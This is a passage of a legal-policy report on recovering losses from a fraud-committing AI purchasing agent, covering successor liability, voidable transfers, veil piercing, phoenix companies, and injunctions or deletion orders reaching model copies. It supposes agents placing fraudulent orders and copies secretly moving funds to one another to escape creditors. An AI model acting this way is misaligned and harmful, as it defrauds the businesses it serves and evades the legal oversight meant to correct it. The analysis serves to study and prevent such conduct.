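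The pedigree log is mainly useful for questions about copyright and data rights. Dogwood would learn from it that the agent descends from Birch's model and Aster's, but not that fine-tuning had made fraud more common. A buyer worried about the agent's conduct should also ask for test results from before and after each modification, the action logs, and a list of complaints.

A buyer that asks for this evidence and learns of a fault may have to act on it. In *Foster*, the Michigan court accepted that a successor can have its own duty to warn the earlier owner's customers. The duty depends on facts such as whether the successor knew or should have known of the defect and whether it serviced the machine. In that case, a customer list and a business card found at the workplace were not enough. Dogwood has a much closer connection, since it runs the copies for Cedar's customers and holds memories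 that may record the fraud. Refusing to read them would be a poor defence, because what Dogwood should have known also counts.

A buyer can also wait for the seller to go bankrupt. An American bankruptcy court can approve a sale "free and clear" of earlier claims under certain conditions. Campbell describes a company that bought an aircraft maker's assets this way and later defeated four lawsuits over crashes, although the courts in those cases relied mainly on the company's lack of connection with the aircraft. If Cedar had sold its business in bankruptcy for close to its full value, Dogwood would have been better protected and the creditors would have had about $1 million to share.

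It is less certain what such a buyer would receive. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that an AI company's main assets may depend on licences it cannot transfer without the licensor's consent, and that courts have decided almost no cases on the issue. If Cedar ran Birch's weights under such a licence, Dogwood might have bought the customers and the memories without the right to run the model.

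## Detecting and undoing restructurings meant to escape liability

The victim may not need to prove that Dogwood is Cedar's successor. If Cedar arranged its affairs to keep its money from creditors, a court may be able to undo the arrangement or make the owners pay. Businesses mainly escape debts by moving assets out of the company that owes the money, moving the debts into a company built to go bankrupt, dividing the business into companies too small to pay, or closing and reopening under another name.

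### Moving the assets away

A voidable transfer is one that a court can undo because it unfairly put a debtor's property beyond its creditors' reach. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act of 2014 or the 1984 model law it revised. Under these laws, a person with a claim is a creditor before a court has ruled on it, so the victim had this protection from the day the fraudulent orders caused the loss.

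A creditor can prove that the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. Debtors seldom admit this intent, so courts infer it from circumstances known as badges of fraud, which include a sale to an insider, secrecy, a recent or threatened lawsuit, a low price, and the transfer of nearly everything the debtor owned.

Creditors can also win without proving intent, if the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value for what it transferred and was insolvent or became so as a result. A company is insolvent when it owes more than it owns. Many courts value a disputed debt by multiplying it by the chance that the debtor will have to pay it. Cedar had $200,000 after the sale and its share of the loss was $3 million, so it was insolvent if it had more than about a 7% chance of having to pay that share. In that case, the victim may not have to show why Cedar sold so cheaply.

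A buyer in good faith normally gets credit for what it paid, so Dogwood would owe $800,000. If Dogwood knew that Cedar was trying to escape the debt, it could lose that credit and owe the full $1 million. Many states also make the owners of a dissolved company return the money it paid them if the company left debts unpaid, which could recover the $200,000 sale price. With the $800,000 from Dogwood, that comes to $1 million, which is what Cedar was worth before the sale.

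Who benefits from the $800,000 depends on the state. In Florida, where each company usually pays only its own share, undoing the sale would raise the victim's recovery from $3.2 million to $4 million. In California, the victim could already collect everything from Aster or Birch, so the money would instead reduce what those two have to cover of Cedar's share from $2.8 million to $2 million.

The Kerr-McGee case shows how large such a claim can be. Kerr-McGee was an American energy company with valuable oil and gas fields, a chemicals business and decades of pollution to clean up. Between 2002 and 2005 it moved the oil and gas business into a new company. The old company, renamed Tronox, kept the chemicals business and the environmental debts, and was fully separate by March 2006. Within three months another oil company, Anadarko, agreed to buy the oil and gas business for about $16 billion.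 Tronox went bankrupt in January 2009.

Tronox's creditors and the US government sued. In December 2013 a bankruptcy judge in New York ruled that Kerr-McGee had intended to hinder or delay creditors and that Tronox had not received reasonably equivalent value. The judge treated the steps taken over several years as a single scheme, so the company could not defend each one separately. Anadarko settled in 2014 for $5.15 billion, of which about $4.4 billion went to environmental claims.

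Three years passed between the separation and the bankruptcy. A company stripped of its best assets can often pay its bills for a while, so such a delay is weak evidence that the separation was innocent. But the state laws generally give creditors only four years from the transfer to sue.

### Moving the debts into a company built for bankruptcy

Texas law lets a company divide into two and choose which new company takes each asset and each debt. Lawyers call this a "Texas two-step" when the company that received the debts then files for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy pauses the lawsuits against that company and brings them before one court, while the other company keeps operating.

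Johnson & Johnson (J&J) tried this in 2021, when it faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. One of its subsidiaries put essentially all of the talc liabilities into a new company called LTL Management and its operating assets into another, according to McDermott's *Third Circuit Dismisses J&J Bankruptcy Case for Lack of Good Faith*. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days after it was formed.

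J&J and the company with the operating assets had agreed to fund LTL's talc payments. This agreement made it harder for claimants to argue that the division had stripped LTL of value, but it also caused the bankruptcy to fail. In January 2023 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit dismissed LTL's case because only a company in financial distress may use Chapter 11, and LTL had a $61.5 billion backstop (American Bankruptcy Institute, *Third Circuit Reverses and Dismisses J&J’s ‘Baby Powder’ Chapter 11 Case*, 2023). The court did not directly decide whether the two-step itself was lawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Third Circuit Dismisses Johnson & Johnson Bankruptcy and Novel Mass-Tort Approach*.

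LTL filed for bankruptcy again in April 2023 with less funding behind it, and a judge dismissed that case too. J&J then tried in Texas with a different subsidiary, Red River Talc, and a plan worth about $9 billion. Judge Christopher Lopez dismissed the case on 31 March 2025. The plan would have forced some claimants to give up their claims against companies that were not bankrupt. The Supreme Court had prohibited such releases in 2024, in the case of Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. According to Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025), Lopez rejected the argument that paying claims in full qualified the plan for an exception.

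The vote on the plan was also defective. Red River needed approval from 75% of claimants, but at least half of the more than 90,000 votes could not be counted, according to ABI commentary on the ruling, and Lopez criticised the time that thousands of creditors had to vote as unreasonably short.

J&J did not appeal and returned to fighting the claims in court. In July 2026 it agreed to pay $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian cancer lawsuits, on condition that at least 95% of the claimants take part, according to ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight* (2026). The first payment, of up to $3 billion, is due in 2027. A week before the settlement, a federal judge had ordered the plaintiffs to show why their claims should survive after their witnesses could not directly link the powder to cancer. Defeating the bankruptcies let claimants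 sue again, but they still had to prove their cases.

Other companies have had more success. Georgia-Pacific, a building products maker, split itself in a similar way over asbestos claims in 2017, and the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina has refused to end the bankruptcy that followed.

The rulings against J&J would do little to help a victim of a small deployer. Suppose Cedar had divided itself, giving one new company the agents and customers, and the other the victim's claim and $200,000. The second company would be in financial distress, so it would pass the test that LTL failed. The victim would have to challenge the division as a voidable transfer, and Cedar would answer that Texas law treats a division as allocating property without transferring it. A court should reject that answer, because the victim loses the same money whatever the statute calls the division. But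 few courts have ruled on this question.

### Dividing a business into companies too small to pay

Piercing the corporate veil means setting aside limited liability so that a company's owners, or related companies, must pay its debts. A well-known American case on the doctrine involved New York taxis.

*Walkovsky v Carlton*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1966, arose after a taxi severely injured a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, which owned two cabs and apparently carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 of insurance on each. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies. The pedestrian sued the companies and Carlton personally, alleging that the companies shared finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

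The majority separated two claims that the injured man had combined. If the ten companies were really one business, all ten might have to pay, but Carlton would not. Carlton would be personally liable only if he had been running the business as his own, for example by moving his personal money in and out of the companies without regard to formality. The complaint did not allege this in enough detail, so the court dismissed the claim against Carlton but allowed the injured man to amend it. He did, and in 1968 the courts let the amended complaint proceed.

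The majority also refused to hold Carlton liable merely because the companies had few assets. Thousands of drivers had put their single cab into a company with the minimum insurance, and such a rule would have removed their protection too. The judges thought the legislature should raise the $10,000 minimum if it was not enough.

Judge Keating wrote in dissent that the owners had deliberately kept the companies short of money and continually drained out their income, knowing that a large fleet on the streets all day would injure people. He argued that the legislature had set the minimum insurance requirement for people who could afford no more, not to protect owners whose profits would have paid for better insurance. Keating relied on a California case about a child who drowned in a public swimming pool. The pool company's capital was "trifling compared with the business to be done and the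 risks of ...". California's highest court treated too little capital, together with active participation in running the company, as a ground for personal liability.

Owners could use the same method with far more than ten companies. In *Teller v Clear Service Co* (1958), a trial judge in the New York Supreme Court found that one family had divided 300 cabs among 150 companies, and wrote that the owners had concealed their true assets from the public.

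Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) found that American courts had pierced the veil in about 40% of 1,600 reported decisions up to 1985. Matheson later put the rate at about 32% and Oh at about 49%, according to *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor* by the law firm FBT Gibbons. In *If the Veil Doesn't Fit …*, Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen combined several studies and found that rates were lower after Thompson's study but showed no significant downward trend from then on.

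These rates don't measure the victim's chance of winning a claim against Cedar's owners, because they cover only disputes that reached a reported decision. They leave out claims that lawyers thought too weak to bring and claims that owners settled. Thompson also found that courts pierced the corporate veil less often for victims of wrongs, in about 31% of cases, than for people with contracts, in about 42%. This is surprising because a lender or supplier, unlike a pedestrian, could have asked the owner for a guarantee.

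Courts' reasons for piercing the corporate veil are more useful than the rates at which they pierce it. Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, examined more than 300 recent decisions that pierced the veil. In about three-quarters of them, a court could rationally have found that the owners had either deceived creditors or improperly taken assets out of the company. The victim of the fraudulent orders never relied on anything Cedar's owners said about its finances, so the victim's lawyer should look first for money the owners took out.

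If Cedar had put each of its 400 copies in a separate company, each company would have been worth $2,500, including the one liable for the victim's $6 million claim. If each defendant paid only its own share, the victim would recover $3,002,500 instead of $4 million. Under joint and several liability, Aster and Birch would cover almost all of Cedar's $3 million share, raising Aster's bill from $1 million to about $1.2 million and Birch's from $4 million to about $4.8 million.

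The reasoning of the *Walkovsky* majority would help the victim up to a point. All 400 companies would run the same weights, and they would probably share a control panel, a hosting account and staff. A court could treat them as one business and make the other 399 contribute their combined $997,500, leaving the victim as well off as if Cedar had never been divided. To reach the owners, the victim would need more, such as proof that they swept each company's income into their own accounts every night. The undivided Cedar, worth $1 million, might count as reasonably funded, but a company with $2,500 and an agent that can place orders worth millions resembles the swimming pool company.

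A victim can sometimes avoid the doctrine, because limited liability does not protect people from claims over their own wrongs. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2002 Texas decision that someone acting for a company may be personally liable for their own wrongful conduct. If one of Cedar's owners personally removed the spending limit, the victim could argue that the owner was careless, but the usual bar on negligence claims for purely financial loss would still be an obstacle.

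| Route | What the victim must show | Who pays | The most it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the sale | Low price and insolvency, or intent | Dogwood | $800,000, or $1 million if Dogwood acted in bad faith |
| Recover the payout | Cedar paid its owners while it owed the victim | The owners | $200,000 |
| Treat 400 companies as one | The companies ran as a single business | The other 399 companies | $997,500 |
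| Pierce the veil | The owners abused the company | The owners | Cedar's whole debt, if they can pay it |
| Sue a person for their own fault | That person's own wrongful act caused the loss | That person | Their share, if they can pay it |

### Closing and starting again

A phoenix company takes over the business of a failed one, usually with the same people in charge, and leaves the debts behind. Starting again after an honest failure is legal and can save jobs. It is abusive to move the business to a new company for less than it is worth so that suppliers, employees, tax authorities and injured people go unpaid. The accounting firm PwC estimated in 2018 that illegal phoenix activity cost Australia between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion a year.

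Under Britain's Insolvency Act 1986, someone who was a director of a company in the 12 months before it went into insolvent liquidation may not help run another company with the same or a similar name for five years, unless a court allows it or an exception applies. Breaking the rule is a crime and makes the person liable for the new company's debts. The rule therefore protects people who deal with the second company but does not compensate people harmed by the first. It also would not apply to Cedar's managers if Cedar dissolved without a liquidation. Since 2021, however, the British government has been able to investigate the directors of dissolved companies and ask a court to ban them from running others.

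Since November 2021, Australia has issued director identification numbers. Directors prove who they are once and keep the same number for life, whichever companies they join. This makes it harder to appear on a register under a misspelt or invented name, and easier for an investigator to list every company a person has run. A 2020 Australian law also lets liquidators undo transfers made for less than market value that keep property from creditors, without having to prove what the director intended.

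A director number would show whether the same person was a director of both Cedar and Dogwood. It would not reveal that someone had managed both companies without becoming a director, or that a relative had served as director in name only. It also would not show that the two companies ran the same agent.

### Whether companies respond to a liability shield

Studies of pollution provide good evidence that some companies change their behaviour because of restructurings meant to escape liability, though lawmakers have less reason to worry if few do.

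*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses a Supreme Court ruling as a natural experiment. American law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay for cleaning them up. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held a parent company liable as an operator if it controlled its subsidiary or could have done so, while others required grounds for piercing the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents in the stricter regions more protection and changed little for the rest.

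The researchers compared changes in pollution at plants in the two groups of regions, using reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so a general change in a company or industry should not distort the result.

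In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases to the ground rose by 5–9% at plants whose parents had gained protection from liability, relative to other plants. Those plants also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not change detectably, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where parents gain most from the protection.

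The size of the effect may not carry over to AI agents. Cleaning up a site on the federal priority list cost $43 million on average, and other environmental laws still applied to working plants. A small deployer faces smaller bills but also much less regulation. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, because the incentive comes from the cap on what the owner can lose. In the earlier example of the spending check, Cedar's expected bill was $10,000 if it faced the whole claim alone, but would fall to $25 if it were split into 400 companies.

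Akey and Appel studied existing subsidiaries, whereas Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, asked whether liability changes the structure of an industry. They reasoned that when a job causes disease only decades later, a large company has both a strong reason to leave that job to small firms and plenty of time to arrange it. They tested this with a regression analysis of small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980. A later chapter of theirs links changes in liability rules to substantial changes in how many small companies entered risky sectors.

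Small firms also enter hazardous industries for ordinary reasons, and *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compared pollution accidents across American states as their liability laws changed, found a more mixed pattern. Strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe overall, but some of the risk may have moved to the companies least able to pay for it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they had less to lose, though their number had not necessarily grown.

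AI companies could divide risk in the same way without any secret plan. Birch could have run the purchasing agents itself. Instead, it sold them to Cedar, so a company worth $1 million handles the stage that involves payments.

Without limited liability, investors would have to watch each company closely and worry about the other shareholders' wealth, since the richest would be the most likely to be sued. Few people would spread their savings across small stakes in many companies. Limited liability also lets someone try a new idea without risking the family home. An agent business may need only a few thousand dollars to start, and unlimited liability could keep honest beginners out.

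The usual reply is that this bargain works only for creditors who agreed to it. A bank can charge more interest, refuse the loan or ask for a personal guarantee. The victim of a fraudulent order or a careless taxi driver has no chance to bargain, and in effect insures the company for free. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should cover whatever their company cannot pay for its wrongs, each in proportion to their holding. Under that rule, someone who owned a tenth of an undivided Cedar would owe $200,000 of its $2 million shortfall. The rule would be hard to enforce, since shareholders could transfer their shares to people who cannot pay or whom the court cannot reach.

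The arguments for limited liability are weaker inside a group of companies. Akey and Appel note that many of the benefits, such as lower monitoring costs, do not extend to a parent that owns a subsidiary. The same is true of Cedar's 400 companies, because Cedar's investors already had limited liability and dividing the business further would only protect them from claims by people its agents harmed. A court could accept this argument without exposing the owner of one small agent to liability, which was the New York majority's main concern.

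### What changes when the asset is an agent

The law on voidable transfers assumes that a debtor who gives something away no longer has it. In *Twyne's Case* (England, 1601), a debtor transferred his sheep to one creditor but went on shearing and marking them as his own. The court treated this as a sign of fraud, and keeping what one has supposedly sold is still a badge of fraud. This is poor evidence of fraud when the asset is software, because sellers normally keep a copy.

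The reverse case is harder. Suppose Cedar's owners copied all the agents' files to a new company of their own and left the originals with Cedar. If the customers then moved to the new company, Cedar's business would be worthless, but the owners could argue that there was no transfer because Cedar still had everything it started with. The court should look at what Cedar could no longer sell, namely the customers, the income and the exclusive use of the agents' memories. If Cedar gave those up for nothing, it parted with property even though it kept every file.

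Copying also limits what the remedy can achieve. A court can restore the sheep to the creditors by ordering their return, but if it ordered Dogwood to return the agents' files, Dogwood could keep duplicates. The files would also be worth little to creditors who don't want to run a purchasing service. The victim should ask for a judgment for the $800,000, because money is a better target than weights, which can be copied. Leibo and colleagues similarly suggest that a judgment against an ownerless agent could lead to the seizure of its operating funds.

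Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than creating a new corporate identity. A relaunched agent can have a new name and new credentials within minutes, and regulators will not detect it with rules about similar company names. But a business still needs a bank account to get paid, and usually a registered company, and both can be traced to people. To catch relaunched agents, regulators should therefore tie each credential to an identified person, as Australia does with directorships.

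AI agents leave better evidence of a relaunch than most phoenix companies do. Matching weights are weak evidence, since they may show only that two companies chose the same supplier. Matching memories are much stronger evidence. If the new agents use a Cedar customer's private reorder dates, or repeat a misspelt supplier code that appears only in Cedar's records, somebody transferred Cedar's memories to them. An investigator can test for such details by placing ordinary orders through the new service. The company may have bought the memories honestly, so the next step is to ask for the sale contract.

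An agent with control over money might move it without telling anyone. Arbel and colleagues raise this possibility with the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If each is content as long as either succeeds, Anna can give Betty everything she owns before a court seizes it. Two copies of an agent with the same goal could do this with their accounts. It would be hard to prove that software intended to defraud a creditor, but the test based on price and insolvency does not require proof of intent. A transfer for nothing by an insolvent owner fails that test, regardless of who or what arranged it. Under current law the money belongs to the people or companies behind the agents, so the victim would sue them.

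### Warning signs that an investigator can check

Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation, so an investigator should look for several together and ask for the records that would confirm or refute them.

| Warning sign | Records to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The price is far below the value | Sale contract, valuations, rival offers | The business was losing customers and had to sell quickly |
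| The sale or division follows soon after a complaint | Complaint dates, emails, draft contracts, company register | Negotiations began before the harm |
| The same people are on both sides | Ownership records, director numbers, payroll, account administrators | Managers often buy the business they run |
| Assets and debts end up in different companies | Division documents, balance sheets, funding promises | A lender or regulator required the separation |
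| Many companies share one set of controls | Bank accounts, hosting bills, administrator logins | Licensing or tax rules call for separate companies |
| Income leaves as soon as it arrives | Bank statements, dividends, loans to owners | The company keeps enough money or insurance for likely claims |
| Credentials change but the customers and memories do not | Dates of new keys, memory files, suppliers' logs | The operator replaced its keys after a security breach |
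| The seller still runs copies | Hosting bills, download logs, licence terms | The contract let the seller keep a copy for other work |

Evidence of timing is more reliable when it comes from outside the company. Cedar could backdate a contract, but it could not easily alter the hosting company's bills or the supplier's record of when a new key first placed an order. Investigators should also compare dates across companies. The Kerr-McGee scheme took years, and a single step viewed alone could have looked like ordinary reorganisation.

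Cedar's sale price is already a warning sign, since it sold its whole business for a fifth of its value while it owed the victim money. Its immediate dissolution makes the sale more suspicious. Investigators do not yet know who owns Dogwood, where the $200,000 went or whether Cedar's owners still run any copies. If the companies share an owner, Dogwood will struggle to claim that it bought in good faith. If the $200,000 went to Cedar's owners, the victim can try to recover it and has part of an argument for piercing the corporate veil. If the owners are still running copies for Cedar's old customers, the sale may have moved only part of the business, and the victim should ask the court to freeze the income from the rest.

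## Choosing remedies that reach copies and descendants

Recovering the full $6 million would not stop any copy of the agent. Dogwood would still have the other 399, all running Birch's weights, and in the expert's test those weights committed 100 frauds per 1,000 runs under Cedar's settings. Large damages push a solvent company to fix its agent. They have less effect on Dogwood, which may own little besides this business, and none on people who hold the same weights but have not been sued.

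Stopping the copies requires an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. An American federal court will normally grant one only if irreparable harm is likely, and courts usually treat lost money as reparable. Under *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a past injury alone does not entitle anyone to an injunction. A victim who still receives orders from the copies might satisfy both rules, but one who has stopped dealing with them probably could not. A state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is better placed to seek an injunction, because it acts for the public.

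Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 relevant incidents. For economic harms such as fraud, the missing element was mostly the legal authority to stop the system. For agents, it was mostly the technical means. A fraudulent purchasing agent belongs to both groups. These explanations are less certain than the 80% figure because the two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of cases.

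### Deciding which copies an order covers

The scope of an order should depend on what caused the harm, so the comparison test matters for remedies as well as for fault.

| Where the fault lies | What shares it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy's memory or instructions | That copy | Dogwood and one customer |
| Settings that Cedar gave every copy | All 400 copies | Dogwood |
| Birch's fine-tuning | Every copy and descendant of Birch's model | Dogwood, Birch and Birch's other customers |
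| Aster's training | Every descendant of Aster's model | Anyone who downloaded it |

In the purchasing case, as calculated earlier, replacing only Cedar's settings would leave 40 frauds per 1,000 runs, replacing only Birch's weights would leave 12, and replacing both would leave 2. An order against Dogwood should therefore cover both. Birch controls only the weights, but the rate of 40 in plain settings is reason enough for an order against Birch to cover its other customers too.

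An order's wording needs care because defendants often comply only with its letter. In *Epic v. Apple*, a court required Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the resulting purchases and showed users a warning screen first. The courts held it in contempt, and the US Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" where the text is silent. An order against "Birch's purchasing agent" might permit Dogwood to run a lightly retrained version under another name. A better order would list copies, forks, fine-tuned and merged versions, lower-precision versions, and models trained on the agent's outputs.

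Even a well-drafted order binds a limited group of people. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, a photo-app company, covers the company, its successors and assigns, its staff and agents, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, but not a stranger who holds the same files.

### What each remedy can do

| Remedy | Who can carry it out | While the weights are private | Once the weights are public |
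|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Operator or hosting company | Stops every copy they run | Leaves other holders' copies running |
| Withdrawing credentials | Issuer of the keys, payment company, suppliers | Blocks orders even from a running copy | Still works until the holder gets new keys |
| Recall or repair | Developer or modifier | Immediate if the developer hosts the model | Developer can publish a fix but not install it |
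| Warning | Anyone who knows of the fault | Reaches known customers | Reaches those who read the notice |
| Deleting weights | Each holder | Relies largely on the holder's word | Leaves downloaded copies untouched |

Publishing the weights makes the biggest difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody can roll back every copy of a published model. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove the listing, which keeps many casual users away, but a determined person can find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Private sharing has a similar effect on a smaller scale. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on data protection, counts weights shared with a known partner among the releases the provider cannot withdraw. If Birch gave Cedar the files, Birch cannot take them back from Dogwood without Dogwood's help.

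A developer that keeps its weights has far more control. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards had prompted the order, so the company trained a filter that blocked that method, and it finished restoring the public model on 1 July.

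**Suspension** needs a plan for unfinished work. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air land as planned. They allowed the fleet back into service only after specifying the corrective work each aircraft needed. Abruptly halting a purchasing agent could leave a factory without parts or an order half cancelled. Dogwood should block new orders immediately, let people complete or cancel pending ones, and keep every copy's memory and logs as evidence.

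**Withdrawing credentials** is the best quick remedy when weights are public, because nobody has to find the files. Perez distinguishes a hard stop, which revokes an agent's identity and authorisations, from a soft stop, which removes permissions or tools. Suppliers could refuse Dogwood's keys, and its payment company could freeze the account. A victim's own defences can also work before anyone has traced the agent. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.

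**Repair** can reach many copies if the maker controls updates. Tesla's 2023 recall of about two million cars was a remote software update, and every car stayed on the road. Repair is harder if each customer needs a different fix. Several hundred American hospitals used Epic's model for predicting sepsis, in which investigators found flaws. *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a 2024 study of abandoned systems, reports that Epic rebuilt the model and recommended training it on each hospital's own data. That may suit the hospitals better, but someone has to test the many different descendants it produces.

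An order to a hosting site can supplement orders to the people who hold the files. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A similar rule for model weights would be easy to apply to exact copies, which have matching hashes. Hash matching would miss fine-tuned or lower-precision versions, so the site would also need the ancestry tests described earlier.

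Few regulators can order these steps. Of the 40 AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and three of those apply to systems already in operation. Vietnam's law, the most complete, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities order suspension or recall. Korea's emergency shutdown power requires imminent danger to life or body, so it would not cover fraud. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could order Aster to end official downloads, but the files already downloaded would remain. No American law specific to AI gives officials the power to halt a running system, so an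 American order would rest on the general powers of courts and agencies.

### Duties to warn and to update

A seller may have duties after the sale even without a court order. Under the American Law Institute's third Restatement, a seller must warn users if a reasonable seller would. This duty applies only if the seller has reason to know of a substantial risk to people or property, and the risk is great enough to justify the effort of warning users. The seller must also be able to identify users who are probably unaware of the risk and reach them with a warning they can act on. A seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government requires a recall, or the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. States vary in how far they follow these rules.

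Birch fits most of this description, since it knows its customers and would learn from the expert's report that fine-tuning raised the fraud rate from 2 to 40. But the rule refers to harm to people or property, so a victim of financial loss would have to argue for a warning under general negligence law. Dogwood may also owe a warning under the rule on successors in *Foster*.

Aster has no list of the people who downloaded its model, but it can put a notice on the model's page and ask Hugging Face to display one on listed descendants. These notices will miss many users, because most models in one earlier count named no parent. A precise description of what triggers the fraud would also help anyone who wanted to cause it. Birch should therefore send the details to its customers privately and publish only that the fault exists and what the remedy is.

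The duty to update is stronger in Europe, although the Product Liability Directive's rule on missing safety updates does not cover purely financial losses. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks its rules and to tell deployers, but a purchasing agent is not high-risk. Even where a duty applies, a developer of open weights cannot guarantee that anyone installs the update, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

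### Orders that follow derived models

The closest precedent for an order that reaches descendants comes from American privacy cases. Everalbum collected users' photos through its Ever app and trained face-recognition models on them without proper consent. Under a 2021 settlement, it had 90 days to delete every model or algorithm built "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information and had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury.

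According to the JOLT Digest, Commissioner Rohit Chopra contrasted the Everalbum order with earlier settlements in which Google and Facebook paid $170 million and $5 billion but kept their algorithms. *Position* (2026) explains that once training has spread the data's influence through a model's weights, deleting the source files leaves the company with the benefit. If deletion costs less than a licence, the company gains by breaking the rules.

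Later orders extended the idea. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes nearly identical wording from the settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-management app for children. WW also had 90 days to comply and had to swear that it had done so. The FTC says the court approved that order on 3 March 2022. In December 2023, the FTC announced that Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had falsely flagged customers as shoplifters, had agreed to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The third-party clause is a useful model for an order against Birch, which could require the company to instruct its customers to delete the faulty version.

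The privacy orders fit a harmful agent imperfectly. They cover any model built with wrongly obtained data, even one that works well and harms nobody. A fraudulent agent's descendants are suspect because of how they may behave, and further training may have changed that. The phrase "in whole or in part" would condemn every translation tool and homework helper built from Aster's weights. For Birch, the wording has an advantage because it would also cover a model trained on the agent's outputs, which shares its behaviour but none of its weights.

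Little is publicly known about whether deletion orders work. Perez points out that the Everalbum and Rite Aid orders depend on the companies' sworn statements, because an outsider cannot readily confirm that every copy of a model is gone. The Everalbum order does give the FTC some ways to check. The company must keep records, report a sale or dissolution within 14 days if it might affect compliance, and let officials interview its staff. Officials may also pose as customers, which for an agent would mean submitting test tasks through the ordinary service to see whether the old behaviour persists.

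A 2026 case shows how little outsiders can learn about whether a company's models have been deleted. The dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on it. The company did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long they had been in use. It said it had not shared the data with third parties, which leaves open whether anyone else had received the models.

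According to *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024), nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company ordered to delete a model it had already released as open source. The company could delete its own files and truthfully swear that it had done so while thousands of others kept their copies.

The agency has also become less willing to ask for deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador, who called such orders "the more extreme measures" while keeping all options open. Neither the OkCupid settlement nor a $10 million settlement with Disney required deletion. The FTC also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, reasoning that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses", according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order*. That reasoning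 would help Aster more than Birch, whose product has one use and acts dishonestly in 40 of every 1,000 runs.

**Removing only the harmful part.** Deleting a whole model is wasteful if one batch of data caused the problem. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), by researchers at Amazon, describes training separate sub-models on separate portions of the data and averaging their outputs. To remove a portion, the developer drops its sub-model. The developer has to plan for this before training. Approximate methods can be used after training, but someone must measure how much of the unwanted influence remains. Birch has a simpler option because all its changes came after Aster's training. It can discard its version, return to Aster's weights and retrain with better data, which would take about one fifteenth of the computing Aster used.

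### Whether to punish the AI itself

The remedies discussed so far target people and companies. Arbel and colleagues would also let the law penalise AI agents themselves. In their view, a penalty influences an agent only if it sets back the goals that led to the wrong, so whoever imposes it must know which copies share those goals.

The law must treat the twins Anna and Betty, introduced earlier, as two actors if Betty is indifferent to Anna, and as one if each is content when either succeeds. In the second case, Anna will confess to what Betty did and take the punishment, and the two lose nothing they care about. Arbel and colleagues mention a real version of the problem from Brazil, where a court ordered identical twins to pay child support because a DNA test could not show which was the father.

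Copies with identical weights may or may not share a goal. Arbel and colleagues point out that a goal can be tied to whoever holds it. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro does not succeed when a friend climbs it. If each of Cedar's copies works only to get supplies for its own customer, 400 copies have 400 separate goals, and a penalty on one gives the others no reason to change. If they all pursue low prices whoever the customer is, stopping one copy does little to hinder that shared goal.

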